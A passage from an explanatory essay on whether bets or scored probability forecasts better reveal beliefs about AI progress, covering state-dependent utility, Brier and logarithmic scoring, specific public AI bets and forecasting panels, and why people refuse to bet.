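2. If he stays paralysed, how likely is it that he got the drug? She says 40%.

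The bet on the first question is called off unless he recovers, so she can only win or lose money if he is well. A dollar is therefore worth the same to her whether she wins or loses, and m cancels out. The same is true of the second bet, where he is paralysed either way.

She also knows that he had a 50% chance of getting the drug. If r is the overall chance she gives to his recovery, her answers have to average out to that figure:

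0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5,

so r is 25%. This includes the chance that the drug helps him. To find what she believes about his recovery without it, note that she gives a 20% chance that he got the placebo if he recovers. The chance that he got the placebo and recovers is therefore 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%. Half of all patients get the placebo, so his chance of recovering on it is 5% / 50% = 10%, which is the belief the researcher wanted.

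The method still depends on assumptions that nobody can check by watching her bet. It assumes that once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care whether he took the drug, which would be false if the drug had nasty side effects. It also assumes she believes that the drug was assigned by a fair draw and that a placebo changes nothing. Tsakas accepts this, but argues that defending these assumptions is much easier than pretending she doesn't care whether her husband recovers.

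A researcher could try the same thing with the programmer if her employer gave a new coding tool to half its teams, chosen at random, and kept the list secret for a while. But public bets on AI rarely come with a random assignment like this. An observer usually sees only one person accept one bet at one set of odds.

### Bettors who can change the outcome

Some bettors can influence the outcome, like the engineer who would work weekends to win her bet. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, analyses such bettors in general, using the example of a manager who bets on promotions. She decides whether her own employee gets one, so she can set the chance anywhere from 0 to 100%. A colleague's employee has a 50% chance if she stays out of it, but she can move that anywhere between 25% and 75% by recommending for or against him. She has no influence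 over a promotion in a department where she knows nobody.

Baccelli assumes that the bettor loses nothing by using her influence, and that an observer sees her bets but not how she uses that influence. She will then value each bet at the most favourable probability she can bring about. She will pay up to $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the colleague's employee gets the promotion, because after buying it she will recommend him. She will also pay up to $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if he doesn't, because she will then recommend against him. The observer would infer a 75% chance of promotion from the first ticket and 25% from the second, but she thinks the chance is 50% if she stays out of it.

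The observer can't even tell that she has influence over the outcome, because Baccelli shows that her bets look the same as those of an optimist with no influence who has a range of probabilities in mind and judges each bet by the probability most favorable to it. Baccelli also argues that, in general, influence doesn't let an observer separate p from m, although some economists had thought it would.

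The same reasoning applies to people who build AI systems. Suppose a researcher at an AI company bets on whether one of its models will reach a certain benchmark score by the end of December. If she bet that it will, she could push for more computing power or get the test run early. If she bet that it won't, she could find a reason to hold the results until January. Any of these actions might decide a bet with a strict deadline while barely affecting AI progress.

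In practice, few researchers would risk their careers by influencing an outcome to win $1,000. The danger also depends on which side a researcher takes when she bets on a model she works on. She probably wants the model to succeed anyway, so a bet on success may change her behaviour very little, and her estimate of its chances already takes her own hard work into account. A bet on failure, however, gives her a reason to do her job badly.

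Hedging also makes her bet on failure harder to interpret. If her stock will be worth a fortune when the model succeeds, she might bet on failure just to have some money if it doesn't. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter had considered buying options that would pay if his new employer went bankrupt, for a similar reason. Another thought this would be unethical, and compared him to a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings and secretly insures himself against losing the case. If the researcher bets on success despite her stock, she is adding to a risk she already has, so her bet is stronger evidence of confidence than the odds alone would indicate.

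### Pride and publicity

The bettors discussed so far were all trying to gain financially. Smith, however, says he bet DeLong that inflation would be high largely to publicise how low it was and to have an excuse to go out for pizza. He made the second bet so that he could write blog posts about having made both.

A motive like this adds a fixed amount to one side of the calculation. Suppose a newsletter writer thinks an AI milestone has a 10% chance, and someone offers her the programmer's bet, in which she risks $1,000 to win $4,000. She has no exposure to the outcome, so m is 1 and she expects to lose $500. If the argument that follows brings her $600 worth of new subscribers, she should take the bet. If she were risking $100,000 to win $400,000, she would expect to lose $50,000, and the publicity would almost certainly not be worth it. Larger stakes therefore make publicity a less plausible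 explanation, but they also give a bettor more reason to interfere with the outcome.

Cowen thinks small bets between individuals are mainly about pride. Smith quotes him as saying that "portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing". In a post that appeared alongside *Bets and Beliefs*, Cowen compares such bets to sports loyalties and says he has more fun cheering for the basketball player Tony Parker without betting on him. Someone betting on AI could likewise be showing which camp she belongs to. A known AI skeptic might accept poor odds on a bet against a milestone because her readers would take a refusal as a change of sides, and someone known for expecting rapid progress could feel the same pressure to bet that the milestone will be reached.

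People can also bet against what they believe to soften the disappointment of being wrong. A LessWrong commenter recalled that the physicist Stephen Hawking once bet against the existence of black holes, which he had spent years studying. If they existed, he would be too proud of his work to mind losing the bet, and if they didn't, winning would comfort him a little for the wasted years. Someone who inferred his opinion from the bet would have wrongly concluded that he doubted black holes existed.

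### When a small bet is good evidence

In *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, Caplan replies to Smith and Cowen that people don't think about their finances as a whole, but keep separate mental accounts for their savings, salary and bets. He argues that someone betting on a question is thinking about that question, so you can learn a good deal about her opinion from the bet. He has a point about hedging. One LessWrong commenter noted that software developers should in theory own fewer technology shares than other people, since their salaries already depend on the industry, but hardly any adjust their holdings. A programmer who doesn't adjust her retirement savings for this risk probably isn't using a $1,000 bet to protect herself against losing her job either.

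Cowen replied that this fits poorly with Caplan's theory of rational irrationality, which implies that people should indulge themselves most when bets are small. Separate mental accounts also don't rule out pride as a motive, since someone who thinks of a bet as separate from her savings can still make it to show off.

Another reply is that m is close to 1 for most small bets, so the odds can be taken at face value. This is often true, but not because the bets are small. For the programmer, a dollar is worth three times as much after she loses her job, whether she bets $1,000 or $1. A small stake only ensures that the bet itself doesn't change how much she needs money. For m to be near 1, the outcome must also have little effect on her job, her savings, her family and what a dollar can buy.

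A retired historian who bets $100 on whether an AI system will win a particular mathematics contest probably meets that condition. If m is between 0.9 and 1.1 for her, the true threshold at 4:1 is between 18.5% and 21.7%, so an observer who assumes 20% will be off by less than two percentage points. Her opponent may be less suitable if he trains the system or owns shares in the company that does. Suitable bettors are harder to find for a bet on whether AI will transform the economy, because the outcome could change what money is worth to both sides.

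## Why others prefer a scored record of stated probabilities

Suppose a forecaster writes, without betting any money, that there is a 20% chance that US unemployment will average more than 8% in 2027, according to the official monthly figures. Readers still know what would count as the event happening, when they will find out and how likely she thinks it is. In early 2028 they can score her forecast without her cooperation or an opponent's.

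People who favour scoring think a forecast is meaningful once it has a probability, a date and a resolution criterion. A bet has the last two, but accepting its odds shows only whether each party's probability is above or below the one those odds imply, as with MacAskill and Moll. A forecaster can also answer dozens of questions in an afternoon, while the terms of one bet can take days to negotiate. Her record can therefore grow long enough to show whether she is well calibrated.

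A forecaster with nothing at stake can write down any number she likes. Scoring is meant to discourage this by penalizing inaccurate forecasts.

### How a score rewards honesty

A proper scoring rule is a way of grading probabilities under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she really believes. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If q is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

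(q − x)².

A lower score is better. Two forecasters who gave 5% and 30% to an event that didn't happen score 0.05² = 0.0025 and 0.30² = 0.09. If the event had happened, they would have scored 0.95² = 0.9025 and 0.70² = 0.49. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Now suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but is free to state any q. She scores (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so her expected score is

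p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't change p(1 − p), which depends only on how uncertain she is. The other term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so her best choice is to state p.

A pundit who privately believes 30% but announces 90% can still expect to profit from a bet at 4:1, so the bet doesn't discourage him from exaggerating. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, exaggerating worsens his expected score from 0.21 to 0.57, and nobody has to agree on odds with him first.

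The squaring matters because scoring by the plain distance between q and x would push forecasters towards 0% or 100%. Under that rule, a forecaster who believed 30% would expect to score 0.42 by saying 30%, and would expect a better score, 0.30, by saying 0%.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and states q expects a score of −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is also smallest at q = p. The two rules differ mainly in how much they penalize confident mistakes. If an event happens, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.1% get Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.998, which are almost the same, but logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithmic score therefore suits risks where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters, but a single forecast of 0% for an event that happens brings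 an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset.

Comparing two people's Brier scores is a kind of bet between them. The forecaster who said 5% finishes 0.0875 ahead of the one who said 30% if the event doesn't happen, and 0.4125 behind if it does. A bet with stakes in those proportions breaks even at a probability of 0.0875 / (0.0875 + 0.4125) = 17.5%, halfway between 5% and 30%. For any two forecasts, the break-even probability is the midpoint, and the stakes grow with the size of the disagreement. The forecasters don't have to negotiate the odds, and neither can expect to gain by misstating a belief.

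State-dependent utility can distort scored forecasts too, though. If someone paid the programmer who might lose her job to AI according to her Brier score, she would do best to state 25%, the probability implied by her price for a $100 ticket, even though she believes 10%. The distortion is probably smaller when only her reputation is at stake, but it can still be large for extreme outcomes such as human extinction, because a forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance would lose no reputation if it happened.

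### What the AI crash bet left out

On 8 May 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, and a forum writer who posts as Remmelt announced the terms of *our bet on whether the ai market will crash*. Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026, and Abramovitch pays $25,000 if there is one. A crash means that at least two of three things happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
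- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

The odds set a threshold of 16.67%, but Remmelt put the chance of a crash, as the bet defined it, at about 25%, and Abramovitch put it at about 4%. We know this only because they published their probabilities alongside the odds.

Eleven days later, Remmelt wrote in a comment that his estimate was now about 12.5%. He found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving when revenues had been growing. At 25% he had expected to gain $2,500 from the bet, and at 12.5% he expected to lose $1,250. He stuck to the commitment, so no one could tell from the terms that his estimate had changed.

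The odds in an earlier offer from Remmelt were even further from his beliefs. He had proposed to stake $3,125 against $25,000, which he took to imply a 12.5% chance of a crash (the break-even probability is 11.1%). When someone asked why he was offering such poor odds, he said he wanted to profit. He had guessed a 40% chance for that year, though he had no precise criteria in mind and said he would lower the figure once he did.

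Remmelt also described the bet as a hedge. If the market crashed, he planned to give his winnings to someone who would organise communities to resist the weakened AI companies. If he thought money would do more good after a crash, the bet could be worth taking even if he put the probability of a crash below 16.67%.

The bet also didn't cover Remmelt's main prediction, which was a crash by 2029, most likely in investment, while subscription revenues might largely hold up. He had first suggested measures of investment in AI companies. Abramovitch wanted a measure that interest rates, tariffs or the broader market couldn't move, and they compromised on revenue. Remmelt could have given separate probabilities for a fall in investment and a fall in revenue, by 2026 and by 2029, without needing anyone's agreement.

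The bet is nearly settled. In early 2026 the forum commenter Lee Bousfield pointed out that the criteria for a crash could no longer be met, so Remmelt can't win. OpenAI had reportedly taken in $13.1 billion in 2025, and Bousfield estimated that both OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed their thresholds for 2026 as well. Nvidia's revenue alone can't trigger a crash under the terms. Abramovitch agreed and has asked Remmelt for payment.

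With no crash, Abramovitch's 4% gets a Brier score of 0.0016. Remmelt's original 25% gets 0.0625, and his revised 12.5% gets 0.0156. The revision improves his score but doesn't change the $5,000 he loses on the bet.

### How forecasts of AI have scored

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of those were about AI benchmarks and contests, and AI did much better on all four than the forecasters had expected. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a 24.6% probability, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

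The worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. If we treat these as answers to a yes-or-no question, the Brier scores are 0.84 and 0.95, which are both very poor and close together. The logarithmic scores, 2.5 and 3.8, separate the two groups more clearly.

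The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much as they did. Without a record on several subjects, readers could easily mistake an error about AI for general caution about technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others whom it surveys. In late 2025 it asked them how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2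 scored 33%.

A reader of the post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. The experts' forecasts were still too low, but the gap, which looks like five years of progress in a few weeks, is partly due to the test having so few problems.

METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected the record to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and its median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

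A different crowd did better on benchmarks. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited its readers to forecast the following year, and 421 people did. Most of those who reported experience in AI were fairly junior, and half of all the forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

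| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
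| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. Epoch AI puts the true figure at about $6.4 billion, but even starting from that, the growth rates many respondents assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion.

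The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks its models posed. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to show that the forecasters were bad, but a reader who saw only their benchmark forecasts would have thought too highly of them. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

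The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 and published a review of her answers. Her predictions were too high for almost every benchmark and much too low for revenue, which she put at about $17 billion. In earlier years she had felt she was making the opposite mistakes, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating how useful AI would be, but she couldn't check because she hadn't registered clear predictions. This is perhaps the best argument for keeping a record, since even an honest and careful forecaster can't reconstruct her errors from memory.

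For 2026 Cotra listed five tasks that she thought AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year, such as organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and five that it probably wouldn't, such as organising a wedding for 100. She is about 80% confident in each prediction, so she expects to get around eight of the ten right. A well-calibrated forecaster would get five or fewer right only about 3% of the time if the predictions were independent, but they aren't, because surprisingly fast progress would tend to make the first five right and the second five wrong.

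Her resolution criteria are also looser than most bettors would accept. If a task is too expensive to test, she will rely on the judgement of friends who understand current AI systems. An opponent with $10,000 at stake would want to know who those friends are, but relying on them is fine for someone trying to learn from her own mistakes.

Panels can get the wording wrong too. After the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers objected to how it framed a question whose answer depended on people's later opinions. The institute corrected both the post and its report in response, but a betting opponent would have objected before the forecasts were made.

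### Waiting for the answers

Many of the claims people most want to test are about the distant future. In spring 2026 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert's date for it is 2050, so the forecast may go unscored for decades.

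A bet on the same question would take just as long to settle, and its odds would stay as first agreed. A panel can at least record how opinions change in the meantime. In summer 2025, the institute asked how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. When it repeated the question, the average superforecaster's answer had risen from 7.50 to 7.89 and the average expert's from 7.86 to 8.06.

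The psychologist Philip Tetlock, now the institute's chief scientist, asked people in 1988 and 1997 to forecast which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last period ended in 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. This is modest evidence that some long-range forecasts reflect real knowledge, because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. Tetlock also chose subjects that change slowly, so the results may not be a good guide to AI.

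Readers can check some long-range forecasts for consistency straight away. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, independently of other years. To be consistent, that person must put the chance of at least one war in a century at 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. People mistakenly get 1% if they average the yearly figures, or 100% if they add them. Like a Dutch book, this check tests consistency rather than accuracy.

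A more ambitious idea is to find out who is good at short-term forecasts and trust their views about 2050. Some evidence supports this over shorter periods. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

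But scored forecasts have not so far settled the largest disagreements about AI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later did about equally well. One reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast but think the scores mean less, a dispute that more benchmark questions wouldn't settle.

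Even a large number of resolved questions may not show which of two good forecasters is better. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from the prediction-poll website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The professionals had clearly won three earlier rounds, by 11 to 20 points, so scoring can detect large differences in skill.

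### Easy questions and absent forecasters

Forecasters can improve their average score by choosing which questions to answer. Suppose one answers only questions where the probability is 2%, another answers only questions where it is 40%, and both always state the right probability. The first can expect an average Brier score of about 0.02 and the second 0.24, because of the p(1 − p) term. Caplan's unbroken run of wins raised a similar doubt, because nobody could say how safe the bets were.

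This also makes a single average hard to interpret. Critics once called Metaculus's record on AI close to chance, and Metaculus responded that its Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions was better than a coin flip. A well-calibrated forecaster who only said 29% or 71% would get about the same score. It beats the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%, but how impressive that is depends on how hard the questions were.

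The usual remedy is to compare people on the same questions. ForecastBench, which ranks AI systems and humans as forecasters, began with ordinary Brier scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that this method stopped working once forecasters were answering different sets of questions. ForecastBench now adjusts for question difficulty and, according to Epoch AI, reports the result on a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. With an adjustment like this, a forecaster gains little from saying 2% when everyone else did too.

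Adjusting for difficulty can't make up for unresolved questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the ForecastBench questions have resolved, and that these lean towards the shortest time horizons and questions generated from databases. A high rank there is good evidence that someone can predict next month's figures, but weaker evidence that they can predict anything unusual.

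The hardest problem to fix is that the people whose forecasts get the most attention rarely submit any for scoring. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies have warned of. The panelists may turn out to be wrong, as they were about LiveCodeBench Pro, but everyone will be able to see by how much, which isn't possible with a leader who says only that superintelligence is imminent.

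OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said, "We're going to see ten-person, billion-dollar companies pretty soon." Cowen, interviewing him, guessed that companies run by two or three people would reach that value in about two and a half years. Neither gave a probability, and only Cowen gave a date. The LEAP panel answered a stricter question, about when three companies with at most five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2032, and anyone can score those forecasts once the dates pass.

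Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools of thought negotiate "reputational bets", in which they commit in advance to what each outcome would count as evidence for and stake their standing rather than money. Like a money bet, this would give each side an opponent who reads the wording closely, and each side could still publish its full probabilities. But both sides would again have to agree to take part, which isn't necessary when scoring what people have already said in public. According to the Hindustan Times, a start-up called Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their past accuracy to choose which ones to use in its own forecasts. Anyone who graded Altman this way, though, would have to decide what probability "pretty soon" meant.

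## What a refusal to bet shows

When someone makes a bold claim about AI and then turns down a bet on it, people who favour betting often conclude that she never really believed the claim. In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not seriously disrupt the economy within three years. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects AI to transform the economy, so people could read a refusal this way.

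### A bet on a normal economy

DeBoer would win only if 17 statements about the US economy were all true on 14 February 2029. Manifold, a prediction market where people trade with play money, opened a separate market on each statement in *Will the US economy still be "normal"*. These are nine of them, with the prices on 19 April 2026:

| What must be true for deBoer to win | Market price |
|---|---|
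| Unemployment is 18% or lower | 89% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force | 87% |
| No single occupational category of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Labour productivity has not grown more than 8% in any year, or 20% over the three years | 78% |
| The S&P 500 is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
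| Employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers has not fallen more than 45% | 85% |
| Graduates still earn at least 30% more than people who only finished high school | 87% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of all income | 85% |

The limits are very wide. GDP could grow 10% a year for three years without breaking the GDP condition, though that would probably break the productivity condition, whose limit of 20% over three years is only about 6.3% a year. A comment under Kling's *AI and the Economy*, apparently by deBoer, explains why he set such wide limits. Unemployment had reached about 15% only a few years earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI, and he found it hard to choose limits that would not make him lose because of some other catastrophe.

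DeBoer's *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* is mostly an attack on prediction. He will take extreme claims about AI seriously only when someone can show him the effects now. He thinks people who make extraordinary claims bear the burden of proof, and that "tomorrow will be mostly like today" is always the safest assumption. As an example of how little failed predictions hurt the people who make them, he notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest, and that journalists still treated him as a prophet.

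DeBoer gives predictions little weight, but he offered a bet on one because, he says, nobody takes scepticism seriously any more without a bet. He chose economic statistics because, as Kling quotes him, they are "more-or-less objective and measurable", while terms like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) let people change the criteria later.

### The chance that all 17 hold

Traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave deBoer a 61% chance on 23 February, up from 60% on 18 February. That sounds low when each limit is so wide, but 17 conditions give him 17 ways to lose. If each had a 97% chance of holding and all were independent, the chance that every one held would be

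0.97^17 ≈ 0.596,

or about 60%.

Treating the conditions as independent is a simplification, because one event can break several of them. A depression would raise unemployment and sink the stock market, and an AI boom might push up productivity and the income share of the top 1%. If each condition had a 3% chance of failing and they always failed together, DeBoer would win 97% of the time. If no two ever failed together, he would lose 17 × 3% = 51% of the time and win 49%. So if each condition has a 97% chance of holding, his chance of winning the bet could be anywhere from 49% to 97%.

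Multiplying the 17 April prices gives about 8%. But the chance that all the conditions hold can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was priced at 71%. February's 61% is much closer to that ceiling than to 8%, so traders probably expected the conditions to hold or fail together. The separate prices may also be too low. Someone who thinks a condition priced at 92% has a 99% chance would have to wait three years for a small profit in play money.

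One Manifold trader thought that only the condition on occupations had more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. If the trader is right, nearly the whole bet depends on what "occupational category" means. It could mean a broad group such as healthcare support, or a narrow one such as interpreters and translators, whose jobs another trader thought AI already threatened. Under the narrow reading, Alexander could win $5,000 because translators lost their jobs, even if the economy was otherwise as normal as deBoer expected. Kling thought deBoer had been rash to include this condition.

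### What Alexander could believe and still refuse

Alexander does not seem to have accepted the offer. He doesn't mention it in *My AI Opinions*, published on 11 June 2026, but the probabilities he gives there are enough to work out whether refusing would be consistent with his beliefs.

A $5,000 bet with no stated odds would normally mean that each side risks $5,000. At even odds, Alexander should accept if he cared only about the money and thought there was a more than 50% chance that at least one condition would fail by February 2029.

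He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also estimates what he calls the diffusion gap, the time between AI that could do those jobs and AI that does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten.

AI can be doing half of all knowledge work by February 2029 only if AGI arrives by then and the gap is shorter than three years. Interpolating between Alexander's dates gives about a 29% chance of AGI by early 2029. If the two conditions are independent, the chance of both is at most 0.29 × 0.25, or about 7%. Even if an early arrival made a short gap twice as likely, the chance would be below 15%.

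Alexander's chance of winning the bet is higher than 7%, because deBoer can lose in many other ways. But for even money to be a fair bet, smaller disruptions, ordinary recessions and the condition on occupations would have to add another 43 percentage points, and Alexander could reasonably doubt that they do.

In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, and GDP "goes vertical" around the same time. If events go as he expects, deBoer will probably collect his money in 2029, two years before AI can do most knowledge work. Kling similarly gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, but thinks many or all of the conditions will fail within six or eight years, and he rejects deBoer's scepticism. At 60%, Alexander would lose $1,000 on the bet on average.

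DeBoer may have thought Alexander expected much faster change than he actually did. DeBoer calls him a signatory of AI 2027, but Alexander says in *Open Thread 412* that he doesn't work for or represent the AI Futures Project and only rewrites some of its drafts. When AI 2027 came out, Alexander gave only about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as it described.

Different odds would have tested Alexander's beliefs better. Six months later, under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill and two others bet on rapid change, but at 4:1 and with more than seven years to run. If deBoer had offered 4:1, refusing would have implied that Alexander put the chance of at least one condition failing below 20%. The offer also reveals little about deBoer, since someone who finds talk of imminent transformation as absurd as he does could afford to risk much more than his opponent.

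### Caplan's argument

Caplan's charge that people who refuse to bet are knaves fits best when someone claims to be nearly certain. Suppose a pundit says she is 95% sure of something, and a critic offers her a $100 bet at even money. If she is that sure, the bet has an expected value to her of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = $90. If she refuses, either she is much less sure than she said, or something about betting bothers her enough to give up an expected $90.

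A refusal to bet is stronger evidence of insincerity when sincere people rarely refuse. Suppose half of the pundits who claim to be 95% sure mean it, and the others always refuse to bet. If sincere pundits refuse only 10% of the time, about 9% of those who refuse are sincere, and Caplan's suspicion is well founded. If sincere pundits refuse 70% of the time, the figure is about 41%, which is not far from the 50% we started with.

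Caplan complained in the exchange on Econlib that he has trouble finding opponents. Refusals would be common if most pundits were bluffing, but also if most people disliked betting, so his trouble doesn't settle which case is closer to reality.

Readers commenting on his 2016 Econlib post argued about why people refuse to bet. One said a very cautious person might refuse even excellent odds on something she firmly believed. Another replied that such people probably own shares in their retirement accounts, and that there must be some odds they would accept.

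What a refusal shows depends on the size of the stake. Suppose a woman has $200,000 and cares equally about every doubling of her wealth, which is a common assumption in economics. She should accept a $5,000 bet at even money if she is more than 50.6% sure of winning, so caution would hardly explain a refusal. To bet $100,000, she would need to be 63% sure. An index of Alexander's blog records one refusal of a bet that large, in its entry on *Rootclaim*, an organisation that offered to bet $100,000 on a question about vitamin D and Covid. One post called the bet tempting, "except $100,000 is too much money".

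Small stakes have the opposite problem. A reader mocked Caplan for risking $100 on a five-year question, the price of "one family dinner every half-decade". Another pointed out that people can call a large bet too risky and a small one meaningless, but that they are free to make a counteroffer. Whether they make one is a fair test of a refusal. Someone who rejects three years at even money but names a date and odds she would accept reveals far more about her beliefs than someone who changes the subject.

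A reader called James wrote that if you aren't confident enough to risk a little of your own money, you shouldn't ask the state to restrict other people's freedom. That argument works for policies that make sense only if a claim is probably true. But someone who thinks a disaster has a 10% chance may have good reason both to want precautions against it and to refuse an even-money bet that it will happen.

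### Refusing for other reasons

The economist Scott Sumner explained in a 2024 essay on Econlib why he doesn't bet. He thinks Caplan's bets were often like "stealing candy from a baby", and he would usually have taken the same side. But he says he hardly cares about small sums at his age, and he feels bad both when he loses and when he wins $50 from a friend. Large bets would also involve his wife's money, and she wouldn't enjoy seeing him lose thousands of dollars on politics.

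He also worries about whether strangers would pay. He knows he would pay if he lost, so the risk falls only on him. If he thought an opponent had an 80% chance of paying, he would need to be about 56% sure of winning (1 / (1 + 0.8)) before an even-money bet was worthwhile. Well-known bettors who agree in public, as Moll and MacAskill did, have less reason to worry about not being paid.

Sumner imagines betting Elon Musk that prosecutors would go after the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and calls the prospect of winning a "nightmare". Thousands of people read his blog, and he says many were trolls who hated him. They would have flooded him with challenges, some too vague to settle, and taunted him whenever he refused. Anyone with a large audience who accepts one bet on AI can expect the same, so refusing every bet may just be a way to save time. A reader answered that betting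 should help with trolls because it makes them pay for talking nonsense, but that would work only if they paid their losses.

Sumner's refusal to bet on the 2024 US election gave readers no reason to ignore his forecast. Before the election, he had written that Donald Trump had a 75% chance of winning and a 50% chance of winning the popular vote. He recalls that betting markets gave 60–65% and 25–30%. By his own forecast, he could have expected to make 20 cents on each 30-cent contract that paid $1 if Trump won the popular vote. He didn't buy any because he didn't want the trouble of opening an account. Trump won the election and the popular vote.

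Sumner objects more generally that demands to bet encourage people to think economics is mostly about prediction. He doesn't claim to be good at predicting big swings in total spending, but he believes he knows which policies would prevent them. Similarly, someone might have sound views about how to make AI systems safer without any idea when those systems will reach a benchmark score.

Religion gives some people a reason to refuse every bet. Islam forbids gambling, and Quakers have traditionally opposed it. A devout Muslim would turn down a bet on AI whether she was 5% or 95% sure, so her refusal isn't evidence of how confident she is. A religious objection is less convincing from someone who regularly bets on football.

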